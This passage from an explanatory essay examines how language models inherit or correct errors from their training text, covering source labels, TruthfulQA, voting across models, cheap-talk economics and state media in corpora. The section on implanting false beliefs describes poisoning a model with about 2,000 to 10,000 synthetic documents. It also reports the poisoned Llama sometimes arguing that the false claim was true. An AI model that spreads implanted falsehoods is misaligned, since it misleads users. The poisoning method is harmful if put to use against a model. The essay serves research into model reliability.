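Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of law questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer has the reverse scores. On a test with equal numbers of questions on each subject, both score 60%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, the model's accuracy on either subject is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, and the expression above equals 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If both write equally about everything, the expression equals 0 and the model scores 60%, like its sources. If each writes 80% of the text on the other's subject, the expression equals −0.36 and the model scores 42%.

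The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose the lawyer is also right about cryptography 80% of the time, and the cryptographer 85%. With the same division of labor, the expression is still positive, at 0.195. But the model scores 81% while the lawyer alone scores 85%, because the cryptographer's bad legal opinions cost more than the small gain in cryptography. The exact requirement comes from the two inequalities that the proof adds together:

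$$\mathbb{E}_x[g(b|x)(r_x(f_b)-r_x(f_a))]>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}_x[g(a|x)(r_x(f_a)-r_x(f_b))]>0$$

The first says that the model beats *a*, and the second that it beats *b*.

In the experiment, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. An expert who was right about an area with probability *s* wrote down a fact from it with probability α*s* + (1 − α). At α = 1, experts write about each area in proportion to how much they know about it, and at α = 0 they write about every area equally. With enough experts, the model came close to perfect accuracy even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. Accuracy rose as α went from 0.8 to 1.

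A small drop in α can greatly reduce experts' share of the statements on a subject because non-experts outnumber experts. With one expert at *s* = 0.9 and 20 non-experts at *s* = 0.05, the expert writes about 47% of the statements when α = 1, but only 16% when α = 0.8.

Abreu and colleagues motivate skill selection with misconceptions that non-experts share. But their simulation corrupts each expert's facts at random, so it doesn't really test shared misconceptions. The model probably still succeeded partly because the experts made different mistakes.

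### Combining facts from two experts

Suppose one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, but a model trained on text from both might be able to predict the answer.

For this test, each expert wrote only true facts from a single area. Abreu and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of these facts. They also gave it up to 80,000 two-step facts for which one expert knew both steps. The model learned the single facts almost perfectly. It scored 34% on two-step questions that required knowledge from two different experts. A model that ignored the first step and named the most common entity of the right type would score about 20%.

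More varied wording in the paragraphs raised the score to 37%. Letting the model name the intermediate entity before answering raised it to over 60%. This step splits the problem into two questions that some expert could answer, so the researchers consider it a case of skill selection.

Their theoretical explanation is that a learner learns the simplest rule that fits its training data. It could memorize every two-step answer separately, or store the single facts and look up two in a row. The second is simpler once the number of two-step examples exceeds the number of single facts plus a fixed amount for the rule that combines them. Here there were 80,000 examples and about 54,500 facts, so the theory predicts that the learner will combine facts unless that fixed amount is very large. A score of 34% suggests that real networks don't match the theory very closely.

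### Learning whom to trust

The vote gives every author the same weight, but a predictor also has a reason to identify its source. *Steerable by Design* (2026) describes the simple case in which a corpus mixes several sources *s*, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The probability of the next token is then

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_s p(x_t\mid x_{<t},s)\,p(s\mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*<sub>&lt;*t*</sub> is the text so far. Suppose engineers' records date the bridge to 1932 in 95% of cases and travel pages in 30%. If the context makes the model 90% sure that it is reading an engineer, it gives 1932 a probability of about 0.89. If the context makes it 90% sure that it is reading a travel page, the figure is about 0.37.

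So the model's answer depends on whom the prompt sounds like, which doesn't require determining who is right. A model would be more useful if it learned more from reliable sources and applied what it learned to every prompt.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, found something close to this in models trained on invented biographies. One eighth of the text described people whose facts appeared 100 times each. The other seven eighths was "junk" about people from a pool of 100 million, most of whom never appeared twice. The junk cut the useful knowledge the models stored by up to a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without any explanation of what the token meant, the reduction shrank to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph.

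However, the junk in this experiment was not false. The token marked facts that were repeated often, so a website that often repeated the same false claims would presumably benefit just as much.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested reliability more directly. They replaced the names of famous people with random aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on "definitions", such as a statement that *xyz* is Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which served as its source. They also trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases. These answers always agreed with the first source's definitions and never with the second's.

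In a second stage, the model saw only new definitions from both sources. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them. The researchers call the differences "small but significant". The effect first became noticeable at about a billion parameters and grew with model size. Training loss was practically the same for both sources' definitions, so the model could predict the unreliable source just as well even though it relied on it less.

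A source's track record could also outweigh the evidence. When the first source was right about 95% of the people and the second about 5%, the model relied more on the first source's false definitions than on the second's true ones. It is less clear why, on direct questions about who an alias was, the model did even better with definitions from a source it had never seen before than with those from the reliable one. It may have mainly learned to discount the bad source, although it did better with the reliable source than with the new one when the researchers combined the two stages.

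*Taken out of context* (2023) used a similar design, in which two sources made conflicting claims about what fictional chatbots do. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models in both experiments absorbed more from the reliable source, perhaps because they inferred its reliability. In both, though, a source counted as reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that common misunderstandings could make a bad source look consistent.

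### Source labels on real web text

Developers usually remove web addresses before training, which discards some of the information Dawid and Skene's method needs about which statements come from the same source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks, compared with 55.7% without the domains. A model trained without the domains needed 240 billion tokens to do as well.

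Random strings worked as well as the domain names, so the model must have benefited from information about which documents belonged together. That information would help it learn from the more reliable sources. But short topic labels worked almost as well, at 56.6%, so the gain may have little to do with reliability. Gao and colleagues leave both explanations open.

The labels also let users choose a source. The same model scored 60.9% on a test of common sense when the address of the trivia site factmonster.com came before each question, 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address.

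Later results are mixed. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) labeled training documents with their full web addresses. After 60 billion tokens, their model matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the prompt included five worked examples. With no examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%. Fan and colleagues could not reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' recipe, and labels that scored each document's educational quality didn't help.

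*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests why prompt length matters. In experiments with artificial grammars, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden source from a short prompt. They outperformed those models when longer prompts contained enough clues to the source.

*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a web page's domain alone helps less than its full URL. The rest of the URL often indicates the topic. *MAPLE* (2026) found a "modest but consistent benefit" from keeping information about where news articles came from. Some developers now include source information at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports training a large open model with the source, domain, language and type of content placed before each training example.

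Models also seem to rate some real publishers as more credible than others. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) compared credibility ratings of eight news outlets by models that process both images and text with those of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses publishers. The researchers treat the correlation as agreement with one professional standard, not as proof that the models can identify which outlets are accurate.

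### When the errors do not cancel

If both chess players in the earlier example lose the queen 60% of the time, the model gives that blunder a probability of 0.6 and the winning move 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, it loses the queen about 98% of the time, which is worse than either player. The bridge's wrong opening year would also win the vote, because most pages give it. Source labels don't help either if every source makes the same mistake. A model can correct its authors' errors in these ways only if the errors are independent enough for the right answer to be the most common, or if the authors write more about what they know well.

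## Shared errors and the pull of consensus

The wrong opening year outnumbers the right one because the travel writers copied it from one another. A shared error can also come from an outdated textbook, a faulty method or a superstition. In each case many writers give the same wrong answer, and it becomes the consensus, meaning the claim that most of the relevant text makes. A model that matches the corpus will match the consensus unless something else in training favors the truth. Something might, because true statements fit together better than most false ones, which could make them easier for a network to learn.

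### One right solution and one wrong one

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) looked for such a tendency in small networks trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appears in the corpus twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with a wrong one.

In some corpora, every wrong solution contains its own random slip. In others, all the wrong solutions to one type of problem follow a single false rule. For example, 3(2*x* + 5) − 4*x* simplifies to 2*x* + 15. A random slip might turn this into 2*x* + 11, which nobody could predict from the problem. The false rule *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c* always gives 2*x* + 5, and anyone who knows the rule can predict its mistakes on other problems too.

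Krestnikov's starting point was compression. A network can store a rule once and reuse it, whether the rule is true or false, but it has to memorize random errors one by one. It might therefore favor correct solutions over random errors, but not over a consistent false rule. To measure this, he calculated

$$\text{share}=\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct})+\sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

where the sum covers every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced for the problem. Half the solutions in the corpus are correct, so a network that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50%.

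| Parameters | Share for the correct solution, random errors | Correct solution beats one wrong solution, random errors | Share for the correct solution, consistent false rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 48.8% |

The largest of these networks gave correct solutions 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random. When the errors followed one rule, no network gave correct solutions more probability than false ones. The scores in the last column are a little under 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, the scores ranged from 46.7% to 49.3%.

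The middle column shows the more common measure, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. It overstates the preference for the correct solution whenever an error can take many forms. Suppose a network gives half its probability to the correct solution and divides the other half equally among 12 wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the correct one wins every comparison, even though it has no more probability than the wrong ones combined. Krestnikov's problems had an average of 12 possible wrong solutions. At 86 million parameters, the pairwise result was 37.4 points above chance, while the share was only 9 points above.

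The scattering is still useful in practice because low-temperature sampling exploits it. When the 86-million-parameter networks generated their most probable solutions, the networks trained with random errors solved 52.8% of problems, compared with 35.5% for those trained with consistent errors.

Small networks spread some of their probability over wrong solutions that never occurred in training, so their low shares in the first column don't mean that they preferred errors. On a related corpus with no errors, a network with 3.5 million parameters gave the correct solution only 64.1%, while one with 86 million gave it 99.7%. On another corpus, where each problem came with either a right or a wrong solution, the correct solution's share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference for correct solutions appeared from 12 million parameters upwards.

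### Errors with a learnable pattern

A false rule differs from random slips in several ways, so Krestnikov also ran a test that varied only how predictable the errors were. He took problems with about 17 possible wrong answers each and changed how he chose among them for the corpus. When he chose at random, networks of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of 54.5% to 56.8%. When the last digit of one number in the problem determined the error, the share fell to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the error depended on the last digits of two or three numbers, which is harder to learn, the two smallest networks gave shares just under 50%.

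This suggests that networks resist errors only to the extent that they can't predict them. The shares below 50% are harder to interpret, because they could mean either that the network had moved towards the false system or that it had become less sure of the correct answer. The data that Krestnikov kept can't distinguish the two. The correct answer still had a 65.1% share in the 474-million-parameter network when compared with only the wrong answer that the pattern selected.

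The correct solution did prevail over one consistent false rule, which added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct. The correct solution's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements. Perhaps the later, correct steps made the false rule less consistent for the network than it appears on paper.

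He also withdrew three claims from an earlier version of the paper: that networks reject a false system more strongly the longer its description is, that consistent errors do better than the truth, and that the preference for truth appears at every size. The first claim was based on an experiment in which he replaced one false rule with two and chose between them at random. The correct solution's success in pairwise comparisons rose from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. The increase came from splitting the false probability between two strings. Despite its title, the paper now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as an established cause.

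### Majorities for a falsehood

Training on equal numbers of true and false solutions makes the truth easier to learn than it may be in practice, since a popular misconception may outnumber its correction many times over. When 60% of the solutions followed the false rule, Krestnikov's smallest network gave the false solution a higher probability than the true one on 72% of problems. With an 80% majority, it did so on 90%. The rule allows only one wrong solution per problem, so these pairwise comparisons don't hide probability divided among several wrong answers. The 72% and 90% are shares of problems, not probabilities the network assigned. A perfect frequency matcher that couldn't tell the two kinds of solution apart would prefer the majority's version on every problem.

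Random errors do far less damage than shared ones. With four random errors for every correct solution, the 86-million-parameter network gave the correct solution a probability of 36.1%, compared with the 20% that frequency matching would give.

The result for consistent errors also seems to hold for ordinary prose. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. Networks trained on equal amounts of real and altered text preferred the real version of a new paragraph 45.9% to 48.7% of the time. The altered paragraphs were about 28 characters longer on average, and he could not correct for this as he had with the mathematics.

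### TruthfulQA

The best-known test of popular misconceptions is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021). It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The questions are meant to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful answer about glass and reflections, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

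The best model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions. A person with internet access and about two minutes per question scored 94% on a sample of 250. Saying "no comment" counted as truthful, so the model's 58% overstates how often it answered correctly. Only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

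Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones in the same family. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. One would expect this if a bigger network matches the corpus more closely and the corpus contains the superstition.

However, Lin and colleagues chose 437 of the questions after discarding those that the largest GPT-3 reliably got right, which could have put that model at a disadvantage. To check whether larger models simply struggled with the form of the questions, they asked others that had the same syntax but did not involve misconceptions, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This result and the similar trend in other model families make imitation the most likely explanation for much of the effect, though some questions probably exploited other weaknesses.

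### What happened to the benchmark

The 2021 paper includes results for some newer systems, such as InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback, and WebGPT, which can search the web. Their extra training and tools raised the scores, but they still fell far short of the human result.

The multiple-choice version then turned out to be flawed, because its true answers look different from its false ones. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% without seeing the questions. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. In that paper, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used six surface features to separate true from false answers with considerable accuracy. They have released a cleaned set of questions on which such features work little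 better than chance.

The benchmark's creators responded to the criticism with a new version, described in the LessWrong post *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Each question offers one correct answer and one misconception, matched in length and format where possible. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot that Anthropic released in 2024, probably came close to human performance on this version. That model is now several generations old, so the 2021 finding that scale makes models less truthful is a poor guide to current chatbots.

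Some of the improvement may come from memory. *TruthfulQA* has been public for years, and *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) mentions evidence that the benchmark's questions have leaked into training data. But later training may also have contributed. Each question comes with a source for the right answer, often a Wikipedia page, so a model trained on the web may well have read both the superstition and its correction. Training on human preferences can then teach it to give the correction. A good score doesn't show that a model could detect a misconception that nobody has corrected in writing.

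### Implanting false beliefs

Almost nothing in Krestnikov's mathematical corpora contradicted the false rule. When he added tasks in which checks from another area of mathematics exposed the errors, networks preferred the correct solution in 60.5% to 70.9% of comparisons. He did not calculate the stricter share for these tasks. A falsehood in a real corpus similarly competes with everything else the model has learned.

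Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied this competition in Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter chatbot from Meta. For each of 24 false claims, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the claim is true. They then had another model generate 40,000 documents set in that world, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. They trained Llama on these documents mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

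The claims varied in plausibility. Some concerned events after Llama's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted recent events that could have appeared in that data, or were technical but sounded reasonable, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The most extreme conflicted with basic science or history, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, not an inverse square law.

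Llama's belief in most of the plausible claims held up well. After training on documents that put the standard temperature for baking cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F, Llama used the wrong figure when it wrote recipes or code for a smart oven. The falsehood also affected its estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment. Telling the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles reduced belief only slightly, as did four rounds of argument with another model that pointed out contradictions. Llama sometimes tried to persuade the other model that the false claim was true.

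Slocum and colleagues also implanted six claims in Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons at length before answering. More reasoning made almost no difference. In one case, the model's reasoning included 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

The extreme claims were more fragile. Llama used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but it correctly identified the law as false when the researchers asked it to find errors in a text. For most claims outside the two most plausible groups, a classifier reading the network's activations could also distinguish the implanted falsehoods from facts.

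The probability Llama assigned to the false answer before the extra training was a good predictor of success, accounting for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. It typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to instill the belief, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a modern training corpus. For the extreme claims, adding more documents continued to strengthen the belief.

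Belief was also stronger when the documents were consistent with each other and stated the claim clearly and directly. Variety among the documents made little difference to answers to direct questions, but it made the belief spread much further to related topics. Citing real institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. This fits poorly with earlier experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, in which models relied more on a source that had been right before. The results may differ because every document here agreed, leaving no conflict between sources to resolve.

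These conditions favored the falsehood, because the model saw the false documents after its original training and the researchers had revised them to be persuasive. A model should be less likely to learn a misconception that is spread thinly through a corpus that also contains its correction. Even so, the experiments suggest that a model's other knowledge protects it mainly against claims that conflict with much of what it has learned, and a false date for a bridge conflicts with very little of it.

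### Why asking several models doesn't help much

Taking the majority answer from several models is a poor way to correct one model's misconception when the models learned from much the same text.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%.

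The majority vote was more accurate than the average model, which scored about 75%. But if 15 models of that accuracy had made independent errors, the majority would have been correct about 98% of the time. Some agreement on wrong answers was also inevitable because each question had only three, and a few questions were unfair, for instance because they referred to a document that the models couldn't see.

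Manrique and colleagues add that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and conclude that the group "knows" the answer even when the vote misses it. That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because fifteen models guessing at random among four options would include a right answer 98.7% of the time.

Developers also use panels of models as judges, for example to decide which of two chatbot responses is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how far such judges err together. If *n* judges have an average correlation of ρ̄ between their errors, the panel carries roughly as much statistical information as

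$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with two prompts each. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5. Adding more judges of the same kind would never get the panel past 1/ρ̄, or about five.

More accurate judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. All three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent.

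Adding five weaker, open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges alone. On a second dataset, which covered safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Adding more independent judges is useful only if they are also accurate enough.

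Hossain and colleagues could not establish why the leading models err together. The cause may be shared training text, shared training methods, or questions that are hard for all of them.

Voting works much better when wrong answers differ from one another. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model produce 12 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, selecting by agreement among four different models gave the correct answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the original model's own most frequent answer. There are many ways to get a competition problem wrong, and the four models never all agreed on a wrong answer.

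They did so on 3% of questions in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and on 14.3% in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options per question. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor. No method that uses only agreement can catch these errors, because the agreement is unanimous whether the answer is right or wrong.

Outside information can improve on a plain vote. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on questions from a prediction market, where people bet on future events. As with the mirror problem, he needed some known answers, in this case to learn how much weight to give each model. On later questions, the weighted forecasts beat every individual model and all the simple averages, though the market remained considerably more accurate than the models.

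### Answers that are more popular than people predict

A minority that knows the truth can't outvote the majority, but it may also know that the majority disagrees. Someone who has seen the engineer's records probably realizes that most people still give the wrong year, while most people don't realize that the year is disputed.

In the Bayesian Truth Serum, which MIT behavioral economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how other people will answer. As Goel (2023) explains in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, an answer earns the logarithm of the ratio of its actual frequency to the geometric mean of its predicted frequencies. People also earn points for predicting accurately. Prelec designed this scoring to reward people for giving their honest opinion instead of the answer they expect from everyone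 else.

He and his colleagues later turned the idea into a rule for finding the right answer. For questions with two possible answers, *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) states the rule as choosing the answer that is more popular than people predict. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, the rule needs only a single question.

Suppose that before looking at any evidence, people consider it equally likely that the bridge opened in 1931 or 1932. They know that if it opened in 1931, 90% of them would say so, and that if it opened in 1932, 70% would still say 1931 because few would have heard about the delay. The bridge opened in 1932, so 70% answer 1931 and 30% answer 1932.

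By Bayes' rule, a person whose evidence points to 1931 gives that year a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or about 0.56. They therefore expect 0.56 × 90% + 0.44 × 70%, or about 81%, of people to answer 1931. A person whose evidence points to 1932 gives 1931 a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, and expects 75% to answer 1931. The average prediction is 0.7 × 81% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 79%.

Only 70% answer 1931, so that year is less popular than predicted. The year 1932 gets 30%, more than the 21% people predicted, so the rule correctly selects it. Prelec's scoring gives 1932 about 0.38 and 1931 about −0.13.

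This works because each prediction is an average over the two possibilities, so it must fall between 70% and 90%. The truth determines which end of that range the actual share is at. If the bridge had opened in 1931, 90% would have said so, which is more than the predicted share of about 81%, and the rule would have selected 1931.

The example relies on several assumptions:

- People answer honestly, and there are enough of them for the frequencies to be stable.
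- They agree on how common each answer would be in each case, and on how likely each case was to begin with.
- Evidence for an answer is more common when that answer is true.
- People who give the same answer have the same kind of evidence.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), which uses Prelec's score to train language models, describes two situations where the reward for honesty weakens. The first is when people already know how common each answer is. If a newspaper reported that 70% of people believe the answer is 1931, everyone would predict 70%, and no answer would be surprisingly common. The second is when people reach the same answer for different reasons, which is a real possibility when a model generates many chains of reasoning.

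The assumption that people agree about how common each opinion would be can fail badly. Suppose 5% of people believe a conspiracy theory and know that they are 5%, while everyone else guesses that only 1% believe it. The average prediction is 1.2%, so the theory is far more popular than predicted, and the rule selects it.

Text can carry the same kind of information. "Contrary to popular belief, the bridge opened in 1932" gives both an answer and a prediction about other people's answers. But ordinary prediction training doesn't apply Prelec's rule to such sentences, and conspiracy theorists use the same phrasing for false claims.

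### A test on language models

Goel tried a related idea on *TruthfulQA*. For each possible answer *r* to a question *q*, he calculated

$$\tau(r,q)=\frac{P(r\mid q)}{P(r\mid \text{“?”})}$$

The denominator is the probability that the model gives the answer when prompted with only a question mark. The score therefore favors answers that the question makes more likely over answers that are likely regardless of the question. Goel's example is a question about which Dutch city houses the government. Amsterdam is a common answer to questions about Dutch cities, so dividing by the denominator lowers its score relative to The Hague's.

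With the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, choosing the answer with the highest τ instead of the most probable answer raised accuracy from 34% to 58%. Accuracy rose in 28 of the 38 categories and fell in 7. On questions about common misconceptions, it rose from 33% to 73%, but on questions that *TruthfulQA* labels as misinformation, it fell from 75% to 8%. In many of the categories where the method did badly, the right answer was "I have no comment", which gets a low τ because it fits almost any question.

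Choosing the most probable answer favors short ones, because each extra word lowers the probability of the whole answer. The division largely cancels this bias, which is a simpler explanation for much of the gain. When Goel adjusted only for length, the same model reached 54%. Picking answers at random would score roughly 46%, since nearly half of the listed answers are correct. For the smaller and older GPT-2 models, adjusting for length didn't help but τ did, raising the largest from 36% to 52%.

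The method also lacks the main ingredient of Prelec's, which is people's predictions of how many others will give each answer. Its denominator instead measures how often an answer comes up in general. On two tests of common sense, COPA and StoryCloze, choosing answers by τ mostly did as well as or better than choosing the most probable answer, so its gains don't come merely from picking improbable answers.

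## Text written to influence its readers

The travel writers who got the bridge's opening year wrong had nothing to gain from the mistake, and would presumably have printed the right year if they had known it. People who write strategic text choose what to say for its effect on readers. A reader can average away an honest author's random mistakes by reading more of that author's reports. This doesn't work on a used-car seller's advertisements, because the seller has the same reason to praise the car in every one.

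### What a biased author can reveal

Economists usually analyze this situation with a model from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose a car's condition *t* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (scrap) to 1 (perfect). The seller knows *t* and writes an advertisement. The buyer reads it and makes an estimate *a*. The buyer wants *a* to equal *t* and loses (*a* − *t*)². The seller wants the buyer to overestimate the car by an amount *b*, called the bias, and loses (*a* − *t* − *b*)². Both know *b*, and the seller can write anything without penalty, which is why economists call this cheap talk.

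Suppose the bias is 0.1 and the buyer believes whatever number the seller gives. A seller whose car is in condition 0.5 would then claim 0.6. A buyer who expected this would subtract 0.1, so the seller would claim 0.7. Because each correction leads to a larger exaggeration, the buyer can't believe any exact number.

Crawford and Sobel prove that in any equilibrium, meaning a situation where neither side would gain by changing only their own behavior, the seller in effect reveals only which of several intervals *t* lies in. With two intervals that meet at *c*, the buyer's best estimate is *c*/2 after a "low" message and (1 + *c*)/2 after a "high" one. A seller whose car is exactly at *c* must be indifferent between the two messages, so that seller's ideal estimate, *c* + *b*, has to be halfway between the buyer's two estimates:

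$$c+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{2}+\frac{1+c}{2}\right)\quad\Rightarrow\quad c=\frac{1}{2}-2b$$

With a bias of 0.1, *c* is 0.3, and the buyer estimates the car's condition as 0.15 or 0.65. A seller whose car is in condition 0.2 admits that it is in the low group, because they want an estimate of 0.3, and 0.15 is closer to that than 0.65. But sellers with cars in conditions 0.4 and 0.9 write the same advertisement.

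A third interval is impossible at this bias. Each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one below it, so the upper two would be more than 0.4 and 0.8 long, too long to fit between 0 and 1. The lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (Dean, 2017) derive the general rule for an equivalent version in which the reader has the bias. When the bias reaches 0.25, *c* falls to 0 and the buyer learns nothing from the advertisement, as with the five authors who would assert *X* whether or not it was true.

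Before the buyer reads anything, their best estimate has an average squared error of about 0.083. The advertisement lowers this to 0.031, and further advertisements from the same seller leave it unchanged. An honest inspector's reports might instead contain independent random errors with an average squared size of 0.09. One such report is less useful than the advertisement, but the average of three is about as good, and the average of 100 has an average squared error of 0.0009.

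Random noise can make a biased author more informative. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) show in *Noisy talk* that a small chance of garbled messages can benefit both the sender and the receiver at almost every level of bias. They recount an example by the economist Roger Myerson, in which the sender releases a carrier pigeon in only one of two situations. The pigeon arrives only half the time, so if none arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent. This doubt makes communication possible in a case where it would fail with a reliable messenger.

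Real sellers who lie also risk lawsuits and bad reviews. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one end of a continuum. At the other end, authors can withhold information but can't lie about it.

### When silence is informative

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied that other extreme in 1981. Suppose an inspector grades every car from 1 to 5, all grades are equally common, and a seller can show the certificate or hide it but can't forge it. If every seller hid it, buyers would assume an average grade of 3, so sellers with a 4 or 5 would show theirs. The hidden grades would then average 2, so sellers with a 3 would show theirs too. That would leave an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 would also show theirs. Only sellers with a 1 would still hide the certificate, and buyers could infer that any car without one is a 1.

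People don't reason this far in practice. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld unfavorable information. Many receivers were not skeptical enough about undisclosed information unless they got repeated feedback.

The argument also works only if the buyer knows that the certificate exists. A language model could learn that an advertisement without a grade is a bad sign, but only if its training text gives the grades of some of those cars elsewhere. If someone decides to write nothing, the training text won't contain even an advertisement with the grade missing.

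### State media in the training corpus

Governments produce a great deal of strategic text and often make it free to read, while many independent newspapers charge for access. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues investigated whether this affects chatbots. Five of their six studies concern China, where they could trace some of the government's own wording.

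Researchers collected about 530,000 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for long sequences of words from these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total, which is about 41 times as many as come from Chinese Wikipedia's website. Among documents with politically important keywords, such as the names of leaders and institutions, 3% to 24% matched. Documents about soccer and the weather matched at about the overall rate.

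Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The wording had spread across the Chinese internet, so labelling documents by web domain would not identify most of it as the government's.

Companies don't publish the corpora behind their commercial models, so the researchers next tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic for memorized text. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state's material and gave the models the first half of each. The models completed 3% to almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of other Chinese web text. The models had therefore probably seen the state's text in training, but memorizing a slogan doesn't necessarily change a model's answers to other questions.

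Waight and colleagues tested whether scripted news changes a model's answers by further training Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favorable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favorable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

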